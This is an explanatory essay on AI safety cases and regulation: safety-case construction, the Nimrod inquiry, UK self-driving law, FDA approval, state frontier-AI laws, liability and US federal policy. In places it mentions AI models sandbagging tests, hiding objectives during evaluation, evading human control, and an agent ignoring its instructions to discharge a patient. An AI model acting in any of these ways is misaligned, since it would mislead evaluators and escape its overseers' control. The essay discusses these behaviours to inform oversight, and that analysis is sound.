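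### How researchers build safety cases for AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims, arguments and evidence based on a review of 112 studies. A claim can be absolute ("the system is acceptably safe"), comparative ("it is at least as safe as the old one"), or limited to stated conditions. It can also depend on something the system cannot do, such as reach the internet. Evidence ranges from tests and expert opinion to formal proofs and records from use.

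They found three common weaknesses. Many comparative claims do not establish that the older system was safe, or how much worse the new one may be. Many cases do not specify how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence must be. At most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release, although released AI systems often change, sometimes because another company has updated the underlying model.

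Their example is a government system in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaces one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the top claim is that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time.

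This is fairly weak support for the claim. The difference is less than half a bid in 200, and reviewers can agree and both be wrong. An AI that shared a human reviewer's preference for well-known firms would make the scores more consistent but the process less fair. Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5 per cent, but they apply it sometimes to the difference between the two rates and sometimes to the AI pair's own rate. If the limit applies to the difference, the AI pair could be inconsistent 8 per cent of the time and still pass.

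### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a more detailed case, for the claim that an advanced model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it is not good enough at them. They go from this claim to the evidence in several steps:

1. Divide attacks into familiar kinds, which testers can list, and new kinds, which they can only watch for.
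2. For the familiar kinds, describe the easiest ways the model could do harm. One is that it helps someone without expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for such an attack. Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters.
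4. Run the tests, with and without human help, and show that the model scores below the apprentice's level.

Each step needs its own support, and the template also lists ways in which that support could fail.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan to take the model offline | Harm could come too fast, and the company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product |
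| The testers chose the right dangers | Risk analysis by outside authorities | Some methods of attack are secret |
| The tasks are a fair substitute for real attacks | Expert opinion, and experiments with people of different skill levels | Evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Independent review of the test records, and extra training on the tasks | Attackers may have better training data |
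| The model did not underperform deliberately | Its results after extra training | Extra training may not bring out a hidden ability |

Some claims have no supporting evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have listed all the main reasons why a test might underestimate a model. Openly marking this as an assumption is useful because a critic can find it without reconstructing the argument.

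The strongest models of 2026 have advanced cyber abilities, so their developers can no longer make this argument. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. A "control" argument is that safeguards stop the model from using its dangerous abilities, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do harm. The trustworthiness argument is much harder to support because a model with a hidden objective can behave perfectly in tests.

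### Where governments already ask for one

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date they enter into force. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

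According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules aim partly to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public, but the duties they impose are more specific. Global Issues' version of the story adds that a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer therefore cannot choose an easier top claim, though it does have to argue about what competent driving involves.

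The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement in its safety and security chapter, which covers the most powerful models. Developers who sign that chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a "model report" for each such model they release. In it, they explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, how large a safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. They must also update the report when something seriously undermines that reasoning. Unlike car manufacturers under the UN rules, they define for themselves what counts as acceptable risk.

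### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many there were. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Most people involved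 assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret what they find as support. Leveson also sees almost no evidence that safety cases work, and concludes that regulators should not certify systems based on an argument for their safety.

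The worry about bias is hard to dismiss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some of the other objections as resting on false premises, call it credible. But Leveson goes too far in saying that the Nimrod inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. The inquiry also blamed decades-old design flaws, budget cuts and reorganisation, and it concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable".

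Leveson also observed in a 2011 paper on certification that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison cannot establish much by itself, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case.

### Making the author look for flaws

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that those writing them would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, and wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that the safety case existed. In the emergency department, nurses would have a major role in writing the case, because they know which fields they leave blank on a busy night.

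People who know a system well may also be attached to it, so someone else has to challenge them. The Nimrod had an independent adviser only in name, which suggests that a law should require specific work from the challenger, not just a signature. For example, it could require the challenger to submit its own list of ways the top claim might be false, and the provider to answer each one.

Leveson's preferred method, STPA, could help to produce such a list. Analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent and work out how the whole system, including its operators, could cause them. A team that applied STPA to an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. Goemans and colleagues suggest using STPA within a safety case, so regulators do not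 have to choose between the two.

Doubts should also stay in the document. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend recording each challenge to a case, usually called a "defeater", and how it was investigated and resolved. In the triage case, one doubt about claim A was that the records might leave out people who died at home. The hospital could check its records against the register of deaths. If it found three such patients whom the software would have put in the low queue, the count would rise to 15 misses among 403 patients, and the hospital's confidence that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent would fall from more than 95 per cent to about 85 per cent.

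A safety case also needs updating while the system is in use. The hospital could decide beforehand to reopen claim A after any month in which the software missed 15 or more of about 300 critically ill patients. If the true miss rate stayed at 3 per cent, this rule would cause a false alarm in roughly one month in 25. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the alarm would go off in just over half of months, so the hospital would probably notice within two or three months.

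### Who chooses the claims, and who can dispute them?

| | Checklist of trustworthy properties | Safety case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the claims? | A legislature, expert group or standards body, usually for many kinds of system at once | The provider, for one system in one setting, unless the law fixes the top claim |
| What can a critic dispute? | Whether the system has each listed property | Each claim, its evidence, and whether the claims together are enough |
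| What is easy to overlook? | A danger peculiar to this system or hospital | A danger that the provider would prefer not to discuss |

With a checklist, the triage provider could truthfully tick "human oversight" because nurses have an override button. Claim C would require the provider to show what happens when nurses use it. But a provider that could choose its own top claim might pick one that is easy to support, such as that the software is no worse than last year's version. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting the top claim themselves, as the UN rules do for driverless vehicles, and letting the provider work out how to support it.

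Developers send their model reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full, so most outside researchers cannot examine or dispute the complete argument. For triage software, a law could require the provider to give hospitals the whole safety case and to publish at least the claims, the main results and the unresolved doubts. Some details, such as patients' records, would have to stay private.

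A checklist can still help the people who challenge a safety case. None of the claims about the triage software mentions fairness, so all of them could be true while the software missed far more critically ill women than men. A challenger who went through the EU expert group's seven requirements would reach "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" and ask for the miss rate for each sex.

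## What do laws that do not aim at trustworthiness aim at instead?

When a challenger asks for the miss rate for each sex, someone with legal authority has to decide whether the answer is good enough. Some laws settle such questions without relying on the idea of trustworthiness. British law compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers, and American law on medical devices weighs benefits against risks. Three American states have passed laws about catastrophes. Other laws, many older than AI, govern company conduct.

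| Aim | What must be achieved | Who judges | What evidence counts | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance benchmark (UK) | Vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The transport secretary | Simulations, track and road tests, then yearly monitoring | Good behaviour in tests may not mean few crashes |
| Product approval (US) | Reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Clinical and laboratory data | Comparing each product with an older one can hide a slow decline |
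| Disclosure and audit (California, New York, Illinois) | Developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and report incidents | State officials, with an auditor in Illinois | Published documents, incident reports and audits | A developer can faithfully follow a weak plan |
| Duties on the company | The company pays for harm, makes truthful claims or satisfies a licensed verifier | Courts, consumer authorities or verifiers | Proof of harm or falsehood, or the verifier's tests | The company cannot pay, promises nothing or picks a lenient verifier |

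### As safe as a careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, consult businesses and road users about it, and get both Houses of Parliament to approve it. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with them than without them.

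The secretary will use the statement to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely", which the UK Parliament (2024) defined as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard". That phrase alone is no clearer than the "acceptable" residual risk in the EU's AI Act. The comparison with human drivers makes it clearer, because British courts already convict people of careless driving if they fall below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and they have decades of cases applying that test.

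The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes to set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this too low. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, that international rules use the proposed one, and that asking for more would delay the safety benefits.

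Careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The same choice between standards would arise in a hospital. Suppose nurses miss 8 per cent of critically ill patients on average, but rested and unhurried nurses miss only 5 per cent. Triage software that missed 6 per cent would beat the average nurse and still fail a "careful and competent" test.

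The department plans to turn the benchmark into a test in roughly four steps:

1. **Describe the behaviour.** The draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving only within the limits of the system's design.
2. **Collect evidence.** Developers can use simulations, test tracks and trials on real roads.
3. **Judge the vehicle.** The secretary considers the evidence with "particular regard" to the principles. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.
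4. **Monitor the fleet.** The secretary publishes a report each year on whether self-driving vehicles are meeting the Act's two goals.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. Deaths illustrate the problem. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death per 200 million miles. By the rule used earlier for triage tests, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was probably lower. A thousand vehicles driving 50,000 miles a year each would need 12 years. Serious injuries are more than 15 times as common as deaths, so regulators could compare injury rates much sooner.

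Testing behaviour avoids the wait, but it depends on the department's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also crash as rarely. A driving test works for people partly because examiners know how people generalise. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also stop for one in a chicken costume. Software might not, and an examiner would find out only by thinking to test that case.

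The department cites encouraging evidence from existing fleets, though it bears on the slightly different question of whether current vehicles do better than the *average* driver. Research by the American company Waymo found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

The Act's second goal covers the effect of extra travel, which a comparison of drivers would leave out. If self-driving vehicles had 20 per cent fewer crashes per mile but led people to travel 30 per cent further, total crashes would rise by 4 per cent.

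The draft principles share some items with the lists of trustworthy properties. One is that self-driving vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. But the department left out explainability and resistance to cyberattacks because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with them better. Lawmakers can separate issues this way when they use a safety benchmark, but they would be more likely to put everything in one document if they aimed at trustworthiness in general.

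The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government planned to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### Reasonable assurance, and a plan for changes

The FDA approves the riskiest medical devices only if the manufacturer shows a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, and effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for. The manufacturer must provide scientific evidence, which can come from several kinds of study but not from isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

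An early AI example is IDx-DR, software that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Its makers tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, with targets set in advance. It had to detect the disease in more than 85 per cent of patients who had it and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those who did not. It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. Only about 200 of the patients had the disease, so the true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 82 per cent. "Reasonable assurance" falls short of proof, but the FDA had definite figures to judge, and it made the final decision rather than the company.

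Most AI devices reach the American market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This saves a lot of repeated work, but small declines in performance can accumulate. Suppose a triage product misses 3 per cent of critically ill patients, and each new product misses a tenth more than the one before, a difference that a modest study might not detect. After seven generations, the miss rate would be almost 6 per cent. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every product with a fixed minimum as well as with its predecessor.

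Certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulatory review because American law does not treat it as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A provider of triage software might try to meet the conditions for this exemption, and the FDA would then have to consider whether a nurse with five seconds for each patient can do that review.

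Devices that change after approval are a particular problem for AI. A manufacturer normally needs fresh permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and monthly retraining could mean twelve applications a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA guidance recommends that the plan have three parts:

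| Part of the plan | For the triage software |
| --- | --- |
| The changes the company intends to make | Retrain each month on recent patients, with the same inputs and the same two queues |
| How it will develop, test and introduce them | Test each version on 300 new critically ill patients, and keep the old version if the new one misses more than a set number |
| An assessment of their benefits and risks | Retraining helps in an outbreak, but could make the software worse for children if few arrive that month |

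The AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment. Under that law, a triage provider whose software is not a medical device would approve its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the plans submitted to it. Both laws limit what a plan can cover. A plan for monthly retraining, for example, would not let the provider start using its software to decide who could safely go home, because that would be a new use.

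### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

Laws in California, New York and Illinois address catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. They cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

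A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

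| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
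| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

These details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

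The triage software is much too small to be covered by any of these laws, however many patients it harms. If the bed-management agent runs on a frontier model, the laws would cover that model's developer. A single patient's death would not meet the laws' definition of a catastrophe, but it could be a reportable "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The laws do not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether an agent that ignored its instructions and discharged a patient would qualify.

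The definition of an incident has another gap. The theft of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a stolen model as an incident until someone was hurt.

Officials also keep the incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Companies might report less if every report became public, but the secrecy means a hospital choosing between two models cannot learn which developer has had more incidents.

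*Newsom Signs AI Law Requiring Guardrails, More Disclosures* (Konnath, 2025) reports Governor Gavin Newsom's statement that SB 53 strengthened California's position as a leader in "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The Act never uses the word "trustworthy". Its findings mention that transparency can improve "public trust", but its duties would be the same without that remark.

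### What California dropped

SB 53 replaced a much more ambitious bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made developers responsible for avoiding disasters, not just for explaining how they tried to.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Have a safety plan, strong security and a way to shut the model down | No such duty |
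| Standard of conduct | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | Follow the framework that the company wrote |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Check customers who buy enough to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models | The legislature, on advice from a state department |

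Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so the same objection applies to it. The two bills differ most in how much they require.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it a "very light-touch approach" and lists the concessions. Lawmakers dropped a duty to commission audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. New York also weakened its law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)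 describes the governor's proposed amendments as "a complete rewrite", and the final law, largely aligned with California's, has no such ban.

The retreat has a reasonable defence. In 2024 nobody could say with much confidence what "reasonable care" required of a company training a frontier model, and courts would have had few comparable cases. Once all the large developers have published their frameworks, courts will be able to see what the more careful ones do. English courts judge doctors partly by what responsible doctors do. The three state laws do not prevent ordinary negligence cases, and an American court hearing one could judge a developer in a similar way.

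The drawback is that the laws do not set a minimum. A developer must follow its own framework, so each promise it adds is another it can be penalized for breaking. A developer that promised to stop training if a model showed a certain ability could be in breach if it continued, while one that promised to "consider appropriate measures" could hardly be in breach.

### The Illinois audit

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly audit the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models and have access to unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but can remove trade secrets and information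 that would endanger security.

These rules would have prevented some of what went wrong with the French breast implants, where the notified body never read the company's business records. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as manufacturers do with notified bodies, and can hire someone else next year.

The larger limit is that the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good or the model is safe. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to have a framework, follow it, publish the required reports and tell the truth. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. This is accurate if "as intended" means as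 the developer intended. An auditor could confirm that a company ran all the tests in its framework even if those tests could not have detected the danger.

This modest aim at least avoids most of the audit gap, because an auditor with the right documents can tell whether a company ran a test it promised to run.

Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, and both require large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

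### Making the company pay

Some philosophers argue that trust belongs to organisations and not to software, because organisations can make promises and bear responsibility. Liability law already holds organisations responsible. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This standard is close to the idea of deserving trust, except that a court applies it after someone has been hurt.

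Suppose the triage software puts a patient having a heart attack in the low-priority queue, and the patient dies. The family would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death. Both are difficult, since even good software misses some patients and a nurse might have missed this one too. The directive helps by letting courts presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's accuracy duty could therefore lead to a lawsuit against the provider as well as a fine.

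Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It works badly for harms that nobody notices, such as an extra twenty minutes in pain for thousands of patients, and for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Imagine a company worth €20 million whose product has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only €200,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend €1 million a year on a measure that removed the danger. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring insurance, provided that insurers are willing to sell it.

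Liability can also conflict with product approval. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval process blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. A company that has convinced the regulator may then have less to fear from patients' lawsuits, which makes the regulator's mistakes more serious.

### Holding companies to their claims

Rules against deception also regulate companies without defining a good AI system. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled a case with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for at least four large hospitals. The company had advertised a rate of less than one severe "hallucination", or invented statement, per 100,000. The attorney general's investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures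 it advertised in future.

Rules that hold a company to its own claims fit the idea that trustworthy parties keep to what they say. They also need very little technical detail, because the company supplies the standard. Their weakness is that they do not bind a company that makes no claims. They work better alongside a duty to publish, such as the AI Act's requirement that a system's instructions state its accuracy.

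### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a more elaborate arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would watch the results and withdraw licences from regulators that did badly.

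California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have applied part of this idea. State-approved organisations could have certified AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The bill stalled in committee, but the idea has spread. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license "independent verification organizations" and large frontier developers would have to hire one for audits. Virginia has passed SB 384, which requires state officials to study whether such a system would work.

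Companies may choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Protection from lawsuits would make a lenient verifier even more valuable to a company, and people injured after a lax inspection would be unable to claim damages.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to identify lenient verifiers by their results, which is more realistic for some kinds of AI than for others. If three verifiers each certified triage software for 30 hospitals, officials could compare the miss rates within months. But if each certified two frontier models and none of the six caused a catastrophe in five years, officials would learn almost nothing about which verifier was best.

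### Does this put trustworthiness back with the company?

Laws that do not aim at trustworthiness largely aim at the conduct of the company behind the AI. Liability law makes the company pay for harm, and rules against deception hold it to its claims. The state laws on frontier models also mostly concern what the developer promises, whether it keeps its promises, and whether it tells the truth.

These laws aim at conduct that people can rely on, whether or not the company is trustworthy in the philosophers' sense. A sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties would comply with all of them. Lawmakers can reasonably be content with reliable conduct.

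These laws still require someone to judge the system. A court cannot decide whether the triage software was defective without some idea of how many patients good software misses. The Texas attorney general could not challenge an error rate without considering what counted as an error, and a verifier needs a test and a pass mark. Making the company responsible settles who must answer for the software, but someone still has to decide how well it should work. The UK's Act deals with both questions by comparing the vehicle with human drivers and making a regulated company responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard.

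### American federal policy

The US government once emphasized trustworthiness. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Its firmest requirement for companies was much narrower than its title. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results.

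President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, a new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That aim is clear, but it does little to define what a developer owes anyone else. The revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations has lasted longer in law than its language about trust. California's legislature later used the same threshold in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed.

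In his signing statement for SB 53, Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" as a reason for the state to act (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). But in December 2025 Trump issued an order that sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes.

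Federal policy then moved back towards checking models before release, though not through a statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

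This arrangement can stop a dangerous model more quickly than any of the state laws, but it does poorly on the first two tests for a regulatory aim, because a developer cannot look up what its model must achieve and outsiders cannot check whether the model achieves it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if those rules are at least substantially equivalent on incident reports, catastrophic risks and independent audits. A voluntary framework for early access would not meet that standard.
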